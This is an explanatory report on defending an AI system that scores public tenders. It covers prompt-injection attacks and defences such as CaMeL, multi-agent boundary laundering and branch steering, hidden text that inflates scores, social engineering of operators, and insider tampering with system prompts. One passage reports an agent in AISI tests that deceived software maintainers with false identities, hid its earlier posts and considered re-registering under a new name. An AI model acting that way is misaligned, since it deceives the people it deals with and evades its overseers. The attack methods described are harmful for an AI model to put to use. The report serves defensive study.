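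AgentDojo suits CaMeL because an agent can plan most of its tasks before it reads anything. According to *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defence, only six of the 97 tasks force the agent to change its plan, and CaMeL completed none of those six. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn*, a test by Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), require replanning. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded on any of the four models in the main comparison, but the agents completed no tasks. Without a defence, an agent built on GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded.

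Li also helped develop DRIFT, which did better than CaMeL in this test, completing 30% of the tasks with GPT-4o. Even so, CaMeL's design explains its result. If a bid says that the delivery plan is in Annex 3, and the planner did not foresee an annex, the program has no step that opens it. Much official work is more predictable. Paying invoices or notifying bidders takes the same steps every time, and CaMeL suits such work far better than an investigation into a suspicious bid.

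CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on professional tasks shared by several agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

CaMeL can also leak information indirectly. Suppose a program looks up a firm's website only if the firm's sealed price is below €1 million. Whoever runs the website sees the visit and learns something about the price, although the agent never sent the price itself. *Adaptive Evaluation* notes that the CaMeL paper demonstrates two leaks, one through indirect dependencies like this.

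The tags can also be wrong. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), as Peters-Gill and colleagues summarise it, found that the interpreter may tag a value as trusted even though untrusted data determined it. For example, a program might set "certificate missing" to "yes" and change it to "no" if the reader finds a certificate in the bid. If the reader finds none, the original "yes" remains and looks like the planner's own value, even though it depends on the bid's contents.

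Most tests of these designs also use fixed attacks rather than adaptive ones. *Adaptive Evaluation* includes one small exception, a test of Progent, which checks each tool call against least-privilege rules. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and an attack written to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the agent used a weak model, the researchers tried only one adapted attack, and they work for a company that builds this kind of defence. The share of completed tasks also fell from 45% to 27%. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how Progent would fare against the long automated searches that broke most detectors.

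### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to keep outsiders' text from influencing what an agent decides to do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that anyone can currently secure a general-purpose agent, and recommend agents that do one job within fixed limits. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

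| Pattern | Example in the tender office | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A public chatbot matches a question to "show the deadline" or "show my bid's status" | Trigger the wrong action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute: the agent fixes its steps before it reads outside text | Read today's questions from bidders, then email a summary to the head of procurement | Change the summary |
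| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and the software combines the answers | One model per bid reports whether it includes a safety certificate | Falsify the answer about its own bid |
| Dual LLM: a planner uses the tools, and a reader without tools supplies values that the planner can pass on but not see | Send a receipt to the contact address in a bid | Supply a false address |
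| Code-then-execute: the planner writes a complete program | CaMeL pays an invoice | Supply false values, unless a policy blocks them |
| Context minimisation: the software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | A chatbot turns a question into a database search, then reports the result without the question in view | Distort the search |

The action selector is the safest and least useful pattern, since it can do only what its developers put on the list. The patterns further down the table allow more complicated work but also give the attacker more values to falsify. An agency could combine patterns, for example by using the action selector for a chatbot for bidders and map-reduce for the software that handles the bids.

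### Attacks on the newer designs

Agencies increasingly connect several agents, and CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend to the whole group. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave three agents, each running CaMeL, a database of job applicants and asked them to send a summary to a colleague. The first agent fetched the data, the second summarised it, and the third was to send the message. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address as well.

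The first two agents correctly handled the planted text as data. But the second agent's summary contained the planted text, and the agent put that summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the hostile instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

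The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data never reaches the receiving agent's planner. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were again fixed, and they never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the test may be too easy for the latest models. The more important result is the laundering itself, because it means that a city that buys one secure agent to read bids and another to send letters may not have a secure system.

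Another attack, which Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call branch steering, leaves the plan intact but influences the choices within it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Because what will appear on the screen is unknown in advance, the planner writes a program with many branches, such as "if a cookie notice appears, close it". An attacker can place a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The model that reads the screen then reports a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it as planned, which opens the attacker's website.

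*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that branch steering succeeded in 89.5% of cases against agents with a separate planner and reader but no policies, only slightly less than the 94.4% against ordinary agents. The paper also presents COBRA, in which the planner decides in advance which websites, tools and values each branch may use, and separate programs check every outgoing web request and tool call against those limits. COBRA stopped all the attacks and, when nobody was attacking, kept 97% of the usefulness of the planner-and-reader design without policies.

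The test behind the perfect score counts an attack as successful only if the resulting action breaks the limits for its branch, so an attack can change an official decision without being counted. Suppose a tender program awards 32 points if the maintenance plan is convincing and 30 otherwise. If hostile text makes the reader call the plan convincing, the program awards 32 points, and the test does not count the attack as successful because the limits allow that award.

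### Corrupted judgements

None of these designs can guarantee that an attacker hasn't influenced a score. *Adaptive Evaluation* reports that the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes attacks that change only text, such as a hostile document that produces a misleading summary. CaMeL's results can therefore show no successful attacks even if an attack makes a summary leave out the other side's best argument, which is what the hidden commands in Brazil's court filings were meant to do.

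CaMeL's tags are correct but do not help here, because the quality score for Firm B would carry the tag "from Firm B's bid" whether or not the bid was honest. A policy that refused scores taken from a bidder's own bid would refuse every score. The city could require that the bank account come from its own supplier register, but it has no better source than the bid for the quality of the bidder's maintenance plan.

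Stronger guarantees don't solve the problem either. *The LLMbda Calculus* defines a very strict one, a form of noninterference, which roughly requires that changes to untrusted text make no difference to what the system does. A tender office that met this standard for the text of the bids would have to give good and bad bids the same score. The city wants a bid's merits, and nothing else in its text, to affect the score, but this standard rules out both kinds of influence.

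Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find a similar limit in software that screens job applications, the closest of their ten examples to a tender. They recommend that a separate model score each résumé, so that hostile text in one cannot harm other candidates. They acknowledge that applicants can still raise their own scores this way, but point out that a "particularly good-looking resume" would do the same.

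That comparison is too generous for official decisions. A bidder who makes a bid look better has to promise something, such as repairs within four hours, and the city can check the promise or write it into the contract. A bidder who uses hidden text can earn the same points without promising anything.

### Partial remedies

**Fixed fields.** The city can base part of a bid's score on facts instead of the model's judgement. The model that reads the bid extracts the guaranteed repair time, the number of qualified technicians and the certificate number, and an ordinary program turns them into points. Hostile text can still make the model report a repair time of 2 hours when the bid promises 24, but the city can check whether "2 hours" appears in the visible text and hold the firm to that figure. If bidders entered these facts in a web form, the city wouldn't need the model to extract them.

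Some criteria, such as whether a maintenance plan makes sense as a whole, don't fit into fields. Suppose the city leaves 10 of the 40 quality points to the model and calculates the other 30 from fields. If B's plan deserves 6 of the 10, hostile text can add at most 4 points through the model's judgement. This limit helps a lot, but B trailed A by only 1.6 points in the street-light tender, so 4 extra points could still change the winner.

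**Rule-based checks.** An ordinary program can recalculate the result with the winner's judged points set to zero. If the winner still comes first, hostile text in its bid cannot have decided the award through those points. In a close tender the winner will usually fail this test, and someone then has to assess the plan without the model's score. The program can also require the model to quote the passages that support its score, then check that those passages appear in the visible text. This catches invented evidence, but not irrelevant passages that a bidder has put in the visible text.

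A model can help check whether the evidence supports a conclusion. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested medical AI systems that had followed injected text and chosen the attacker's answer. A checker that compared the injected text with the medical observations classified the text as unsupported in about 84% of those cases. A defence that uses this check reduced the success rate of attacks designed against it from 19–52% to 3–14%. A tender office would probably gain less, because the bidder also wrote most of the evidence that a checker would compare with the bid.

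**Separate scoring.** If one model reads all the bids together, B can include text that lowers A's score. Using a separate model for each bid prevents this, but the city also has to combine the scores safely. Each bid's price points depend on the lowest price in the tender. Suppose B's owner enters a third firm with a worthless plan and a price of €100,000. A's price points fall from 40 to 4, and B's fall from 36.4 to 3.6. After points for quality and delivery are added, B beats A by 48.6 to 47. The third firm loses too, so it never has to do the work. This trick needs no AI, and the city can prevent it by excluding unrealistic bids before calculating points. If the software took prices from the text of the bids, a model that misread a price could have the same effect.

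**Several models.** The city can have three different models score each bid and use the middle score, so that a bidder has to fool at least two of them. If hostile text fools each model with probability p, and the models fail independently, the chance of fooling two or more is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

When a system uses the middle of three models' scores, an attacker generally has to fool at least two models to control the result. If each model has a 10% chance of being fooled, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are fooled is 2.8%. If the same texts fool all three, the chance stays at 10%, so the extra models add no protection. If the models react identically half the time and independently otherwise, the chance is 6.4%. The middle score is safer than the average because a single fooled model can pull the average as far as its score allows.

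In the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks that beat the most robust model often worked on other models too, which suggests that different models often make the same errors. Those attacks made agents take forbidden actions, so the overlap could be larger or smaller for attacks that inflate scores. A city could measure this overlap by running the test with old bids on all three models.

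What the extra model sees also matters. Foerster and colleagues examined a defence in which a second model checks whether the first has clicked on the right part of the screen. The defence relies on the observation that images made to deceive one model seldom deceive another. The researchers got around it with an altered advertisement that made the first model give an answer that looked right to the checker, so the attacker didn't need to fool both models with the same image. Three models that score a bid independently avoid this weakness, but a model that only reviews another's reasons may accept them because they are well written.

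All these controls depend on the people who run them. If an official pastes a paragraph from a bid into a request to CaMeL, the system treats that paragraph as trusted and passes it to the planner. An administrator can delete the policy that blocks payments to unknown accounts, or switch off two of the three models. An attacker who can't get past the code may find it easier to deceive the administrator.

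## How attackers deceive the people who run the system

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving access, information or approval. It works against a tender office even if the model and the code have no flaws, because the deceived employee already has the right to do what the attacker wants.

### What each operator can give away

The tender office's operators hold different powers, so an attacker would tell each of them a different story and ask for something different.

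| Operator | Whom the attacker might imitate | What a successful deception yields |
|---|---|---|
| Help desk | An official who has lost a phone | A reset password for that official's account |
| Administrator | A supplier's technician with an urgent repair | A new account, a new tool permission for the agent or a disabled log |
| Prompt editor | A senior colleague with a late correction to the criteria | An edited system prompt |
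| Supplier | The city's IT department | A changed setting, or access through the supplier's support account |
| Approving official | A colleague who is sharing a file | The official's login, and with it the power to sign |

An attacker could also leave the official's account alone and get the official to sign a bad award, which is a separate problem.

An edited system prompt helps a bidder more than hostile text in a bid, because the instruction hierarchy ranks the system prompt highest. Suppose the new sentence gives extra credit to firms with a depot near the city centre, and only Firm B has one. This sentence looks like an ordinary criterion and affects every tender until someone compares the prompt with the published criteria. Disabling the log does not win a contract by itself, but it removes the evidence of who changed the prompt.

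After such a deception, software can't easily tell the attacker from the employee. A system checks the password and any second proof of identity at login, and after that it checks only what the account may do. It also gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that stands in for the password so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. The system treats anyone who holds the password or the cookie as the employee. If an attacker uses the administrator's account to give the agent access to payments, the access controls allow the change and the log records the administrator's name. A design such as CaMeL then enforces whatever policy the attacker has left in place.

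Least privilege still helps, because an attacker who steals an account can do only what its owner could. With a junior employee's account, the attacker may have to deceive a second person to reach anything valuable.

### The stages of an attack

Most attacks of this kind start with research into who can grant access and what that person would expect to hear. Public bodies make this research fairly easy because they publish staff directories, name a contact in each tender and announce which company supplies their software.

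The attacker then prepares a pretext, a false story that explains who is asking and why. In a fraud described in a US indictment unsealed in November 2026, the pretext was a secret company takeover. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* reports that the accused allegedly picked out accounting employees who could approve large transfers and wrote to them posing as their chief executive. The employees had to sign a confidentiality agreement, which gave them a reason not to ask colleagues about the request.

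Attackers can contact operators by email, text message or phone. A phishing message imitates a trusted sender to get the recipient to enter a password or open a file, and a spear phishing message is written for one particular person. On the phone, an attacker can pose as the help desk and call an employee, or pose as an employee and ask the help desk for a new password. Voice cloning software makes both easier. It uses recordings of a person to speak any text in their voice, and many senior officials have hours of speeches online that an attacker could use. In the takeover fraud, the accused allegedly used cloning to imitate the chief executive's voice, and sometimes face, in calls to the employees.

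Careful attackers often ask for nothing at first. In July 2026, a Chinese-aligned espionage group posed as a former White House science official and invited US experts on AI policy to join an advisory committee that did not exist. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) describes the emails, which Proofpoint analysed. The first emails contained no malicious link, and the group sent one only to people who replied, who by then thought they were talking to someone they knew.

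The link led to the request, a fake login window for Microsoft's file storage service. The attackers' software passed whatever the victim typed, including one-time codes, to Microsoft's real servers and was designed to collect the session cookie when the login succeeded. With the cookie, the attackers could read the victim's files. An attacker at this final stage can also write to the victim's colleagues from a genuine account, which makes the next deception easier.

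### The Twitter takeover of July 2020

In July 2020, attackers deceived Twitter's staff and took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and Elon Musk. The New York Department of Financial Services investigated because the attackers had also hijacked accounts of cryptocurrency companies it regulates. The department used subpoenas, interviews and internal documents (CNN, 2020), so the public knows more about this attack than about most others.

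IT World Canada gives the fullest account of the department's findings. On the afternoon of 14 July, the attackers phoned several employees and said they were calling from Twitter's help desk about a fault with the VPN, the encrypted connection staff use to reach the company's network from home. Many employees had recently started working remotely and VPN faults were common, so the call seemed plausible. The callers also knew personal details about the employees.

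The attackers sent Twitter employees to a copy of the company's VPN login page at a similar web address. When an employee entered a password there, the attackers typed it into the real page. Twitter also required a second proof of identity, which the employee supplied while trying to log in. According to IT World Canada, the attackers could copy the employee's one-time code from the fake page to the real one, while CNN writes that the employee completed the prompt that the attackers' login had triggered.

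Some employees became suspicious and reported the calls to Twitter's fraud team, but at least one believed the story. That employee's account could not open the tools for managing users' accounts, so the attackers used it to read internal pages and learn how the company worked. The next day they targeted employees who had access to the tools, some of whom handled court orders and other legal requests. According to Cooley (2020), in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release*, four employees gave up their logins. More than 1,000 employees had access to the tools at the time.

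The attackers first took over short usernames they could resell. They then moved on to celebrities' accounts, where they promised to double any bitcoin people sent them, and collected about $118,000. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) counts 130 targeted accounts. The attackers tweeted from 45 of them and opened the private messages of 36, including those of an elected official in the Netherlands. The department found that they used no malware and exploited no flaw in the software.

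A US court later sentenced one conspirator, Joseph O'Connor, to five years in prison for this and other crimes. He had agreed to pay $10,000 for one stolen account, according to *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

The attack could have done far more damage, and the department worried that someone might use such access to move markets or interfere in an election. These attackers wanted quick money, and Twitter noticed them within hours because they tweeted. An attacker who had edited one sentence in a tender office's system prompt would have no reason to do anything so visible.

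### Impersonations of government officials

In May 2025, the FBI warned that attackers had been posing as senior US officials since April in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the people they approached were current or former federal or state officials or their contacts. After some friendly conversation, the attackers sent a malicious link, presented as a way to move to another messaging app. The FBI noted that once attackers take over an account, they can approach or impersonate the contacts they find in it.

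In December 2025, the FBI said it had evidence that the campaign dated back to 2023, CyberScoop reported, with attackers posing as White House staff, cabinet-level officials, members of Congress and state officials. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025) reports that once a victim answered, the attackers chatted about current events, asked about US policy, proposed meetings with important people, and requested copies of personal documents or a wire transfer.

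Other attackers don't need the victim's password. In a campaign that the FBI has followed since late 2025, they pose as officials, journalists or other public figures and ask the victim to review a draft. To open it, the victim grants an app access to their Microsoft or Google account. This bypasses both the password and the second login check, according to SC Media's *FBI warns of sophisticated phishing attacks targeting high-profile individuals*. Changing the password doesn't revoke this access, so the victim has to remove the app in the account settings.

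Foreign intelligence services use similar methods. In June 2026, the FBI warned that Russian officers were trying to steal high-risk users' recovery keys for backups of Signal, an encrypted messaging app (Muncaster, *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*, 2026). Criminals also imitate public bodies. Before the US midterm elections, the FBI described messages that falsely told people they weren't registered to vote and linked to a fake state registration page (Help Net Security, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*, 2026).

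None of these warnings mentions an attack on the operators of a government AI system, but those operators use the same kinds of phones, email and cloud accounts as the people who were targeted. An administrator is also less likely than a cabinet secretary to have a security team.

### How AI changes the cost

Spear phishing used to take a person's time for every target. Suppose a fraudster needs an hour, valued at €40, to research one employee and write a convincing message. Writing to all 50 people who could alter a city's tender system would cost €2,000. If the attack brings in €500 on average, it loses money. If software does the same work for €0.20 per person, the campaign costs €10 and is profitable, ignoring any penalty. Cheap automation therefore matters most for small agencies and junior staff, who were previously not worth targeting.

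In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues tested an AI tool that collected information about each person, built a profile and wrote a phishing email. They divided 101 participants into four groups. Of those who received ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with.

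The experiment shows that a language model from 2024 could write personalized phishing emails with links that many people clicked. It can't show that the AI was exactly as good as the experts, because each group had only about 25 people, which gives the 54% click rates a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. A click is only the first step, since the victim still has to enter a password or open a file.

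Newer research suggests that AI can also handle the conversation that follows. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. The AI models moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had picked the topics and prepared for hours, and could win cash prizes.

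In the last experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to a charity. A conversation with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a chat about something else, and a conversation with an AI model raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI models' advantage came from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

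These results carry over only partly to a tender office. The effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but an attacker who wants a password needs to convince someone for only a few minutes. However, nobody can deliver 300 words in a second over the phone, and a help desk would find that much text at once odd. The participants also knew they were taking part in a study, and nobody asked them to break a rule at work. The experiments tested arguments about policy, so they provide little evidence about impersonation, which is an attacker's main task.

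In July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent came closer to a real attack when it tried to get malicious code into an outside software project. It left instructions for other agents and also tried to deceive people. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes how the agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

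The agent did the research, invented a pretext, made contact and made its request without a person directing any step, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The behaviour was rare and occurred under unusual conditions. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and 17 of the 19 actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The testers had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a faulty instruction made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, leaves open how far the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

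The attempt failed because a careful person looked at the code. AISI warns that in several cases failure and success were close, and the outcome depended on human vigilance. An agent can try the same approach on hundreds of maintainers, or on the administrators of hundreds of cities, and it needs only one of them to be careless.

### Staff training

Many organisations respond to these attacks by training their staff. After the Twitter case, Cooley said regular training in spotting phishing was critical. Researchers have since tested such training more thoroughly than any other common defence, and the results have been disappointing.

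Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Over eight months in 2023, the organisers sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees, whom they had randomly assigned to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page with either a text or an interactive exercise. In the fifth, they saw an error message.

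On average, the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The email's subject made a much bigger difference. In the untrained group, 1.6% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, and 31% clicked on one about the vacation policy. Employees also had to take a security course every year, and those who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year earlier.

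One reason is that few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful anyway.

The trial counted clicks on emails, so training a help desk to handle phone calls might work better. Still, the result suggests that an agency would gain more by reducing the number of people who can be deceived into giving something away. Suppose 20 employees can change the tender system and a good lure works on each of them 10% of the time, independently. The chance that it works on at least one is 88%. If training lowers the rate by 1.7 points, to 8.3%, the chance is still 82%. If the city instead cuts the number of employees with access from 20 to three and the rate stays at 10%, the chance falls to 27%. Twitter cut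 access in this way after the attack and accepted slower support as a result.

### Login, call-backs and delays

Twitter also replaced its app-based second login check with physical security keys, small devices that sign a random number from the website together with the web address the browser is connected to. If an employee uses the key on a fake page, the signature contains the fake address and the real site rejects it, even if the employee notices nothing wrong. One-time codes aren't tied to a web address, so attackers could pass them on in real time at Twitter and could try the same against the AI policy experts.

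The argument for security keys rests on this mechanism and on the failure of codes, rather than on a trial like the one in San Diego. It is still strong, because the protection doesn't depend on people paying attention. But the keys don't stop a victim from logging in properly and then granting access to a malicious app, so the agency should let only administrators approve new apps. Attackers will also phone the help desk if it registers new keys for any caller with a good story.

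A call-back check is meant to catch a caller who is impersonating someone. The employee hangs up, independently finds the number of the person the caller claimed to be, and calls it. Even a perfect voice clone doesn't help an attacker who doesn't control that line. The FBI recommends these checks. It also advises people to listen for signs of cloning, but says a clone can sound nearly identical to the real voice. It gives no figures on how often call-backs stop an attack or how often staff skip them when a caller claims to be in a hurry.

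The check fails if the attacker supplies the second contact. In the takeover fraud, the false chief executive referred employees to a lawyer to confirm the deal. The lawyer's name belonged to a real person at an international firm, but the person on the phone was another fraudster. Attackers can also take over a mobile number by getting it linked to their own SIM card. O'Connor and his accomplices did this to at least three executives of a cryptocurrency company in 2019 and stole about $794,000. To confirm a change to the tender system, it would be safer to call an office line or ask for a visit in person.

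Delays help after an employee has believed the attacker's story. In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment bank authorised a transfer of about $2.85 million to fraudsters, but the bank's back office stopped it before the money left. Prosecutors also list six successful thefts from other organisations, totalling about $32 million. We don't know whether those organisations had a similar check. Some cryptocurrency companies allow transfers only to addresses they have already approved, and adding a new one can take a day or more.

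A city could apply the same idea to the system prompt, the agent's tool permissions and the log settings. A change would take effect only after a day, and the software would notify everyone responsible for the system. At Twitter, several employees reported the strange calls, and a delay before control of an account changed might have given the company time to act on their reports. Switching the agent off or withdrawing someone's access should still take effect immediately. The delay helps only if a second, honest person examines the pending change.

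## Bribery, coercion and misuse by insiders

An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, willingly or under pressure. In the tender office, any of the operators could be one. Security keys, call-backs and delays protect employees who would refuse a request if they knew who was behind it, but they do much less when an employee knows and goes ahead anyway.

### Four reasons to edit a prompt

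Suppose the employee who edits the prompt for the tender office's AI system adds a sentence that gives extra credit to firms with a depot near the city centre, and only Firm B has one. Someone may have deceived her with a forged message from a senior colleague. Firm B may have bribed her, or someone may have threatened to hurt her family. Or she may own a share of Firm B and have thought of the change herself.

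Login checks and awareness training can help only if the prompt editor was deceived. If she was bribed or coerced, or is misusing her access for her own ends, a login check correctly confirms her identity, and her security key works because she is on the real site. If a colleague calls back to confirm the change, she confirms it. Training in how to spot false messages doesn't help because she hasn't received one.

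If Firm B offers a bribe, the risk of getting caught matters more. She gains on average if the bribe exceeds qL, where, as before, q is the chance of getting caught and L is the resulting loss. If she stands to lose €200,000 in pay, pension and fines, and the chance is 2%, the bribe must exceed €4,000. If better records raise the chance to 30%, it must exceed €60,000. Few people calculate like this. Many would refuse any sum, and someone with gambling debts might accept far less.

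Penalties are a weak deterrent against coercion, because the editor also loses something by refusing. She needs a confidential way to report the threat, and it helps if she can't carry out the attacker's demand alone. Training helps somewhat if it tells staff whom to call. An editor who acts for her own benefit is the hardest to detect, since there is no briber who might confess and no payment to trace.

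### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

In May 2025, the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support agents outside the United States to copy customer data. The agents could see names, addresses, account balances and images of identity documents, but could not access passwords or move money. The criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their funds. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information about them.

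Coinbase reported in a filing with the state of Maine that about 69,000 people were affected. It estimated that the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million, mostly to repair the damage and repay customers who had been tricked.

In the months before the criminals wrote to demand money, Coinbase had caught support agents looking at data without a business reason and dismissed them. It concluded that these cases belonged to one campaign only after the demand arrived. An agency that treats each suspicious lookup as one employee's misconduct could also miss a coordinated campaign.

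Least privilege limited what the bribed agents could do, but they could still do harm with read access alone. In a tender office, a support worker at the AI system's supplier with read-only access could sell bidders' sealed prices to their rivals. They could also sell the system prompt and the names of the AI agent's tools, which would help an outsider write a better prompt injection.

### Albania's AI minister

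Diella began in January 2025 as an AI chatbot on e-Albania, the Albanian government's portal for public services. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would become a minister and oversee public procurement. He said it would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

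The people who run a language model have bank accounts and families, so they can be bribed or threatened in ways the model cannot. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and operates Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Anliker writes in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung that AKSHI answers directly to the prime minister.

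Kayser-Bril notes in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that, under a decree of 19 September 2025, Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry. The decree makes him responsible for how Diella works but does not settle who is legally answerable for a particular decision. The opposition Democratic Party has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

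Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the research group AlgorithmWatch, warned early on that someone could change Diella's code or poison its training data to favour certain bidders without leaving a trace. Asllani (2025) also listed cyber threats and algorithmic bias among the risks in *The Future of AI Governance*. Both assumed that Diella would have real power over tenders.

A year later, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) could not establish what role Diella played in procurement, ABC Color reports. The head of the Public Procurement Agency told BIRN that the project was "still in development" and its technical specifications had only just been drafted. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence of an AI that makes decisions by itself. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister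 also describes AI in procurement as a goal she hoped to reach by the following autumn.

In November 2026, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella on procurement. He also said that anyone with doubts would be able to check the whole process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. That answers part of Kayser-Bril's warning if the people checking get a complete record.

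### The case against AKSHI's leaders

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) took action against eight people over tenders at the agency AKSHI. A court placed the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, allegedly led.

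Investigators were examining 12 tenders at the time and believed that bidders might have dictated the criteria, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*. By August 2026 they had examined 19, with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the group of choosing winners in advance and inflating prices.

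Prosecutors also allege kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, reported these claims, which IntelliNews summarises in *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

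No court has yet ruled on these allegations. French police arrested Beqiraj in July 2026, and Albanian police arrested Agasi in August. That month the investigation was still open, and prosecutors had charged several people but indicted nobody. A court had approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, although an appeals court later overturned part of what the prosecutors requested. In November, Karçanaj, by then the former director, was required to report to prosecutors, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*.

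Rama's office did not answer questions about the December operation before Tirana Times published its report. ABC Color reports no sign so far that anyone used Diella in the alleged scheme, and according to IntelliNews, the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development.

The case therefore isn't an example of a manipulated AI system, but it matters because prosecutors accuse the people who ran the agency responsible for the system, and those people would have been able to approve changes to it. Some of the alleged methods would also have worked against an AI evaluator that nobody had tampered with. If a favoured firm writes the criteria, a model that applies them correctly will choose that firm. The alleged threats targeted rival bidders who had appealed, and a model can't examine an appeal that a bidder has withdrawn out of fear.

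### The changes to Grok's system prompt

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. The company did not name the person or explain the motive.

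In a similar incident in February, users had found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes in May, and by its own account the person who made the change circumvented it. A written rule that a colleague must review each change is therefore weak protection if one employee can still put the new text into operation. xAI promised further checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's system prompts. Publication lets outsiders spot a suspicious sentence, but they can't tell from a published file whether the running system uses the same text.

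These accounts come from the company, and Grok held no official authority on X. Users also noticed the May change quickly because the answers were clearly out of place, which a slightly higher tender score would not be.

### Approving a change

In a well-protected tender office, the prompt editor would have to submit the depot sentence for review, with a reason, before adding it. The software would show a reviewer which words had changed and how the new prompt scored a set of old bids. If Firm B's past bids scored higher than before, the reviewer could ask why. The same procedure should apply to tool permissions, log settings and the policies that block certain payments, since an insider could do as much damage by changing those.

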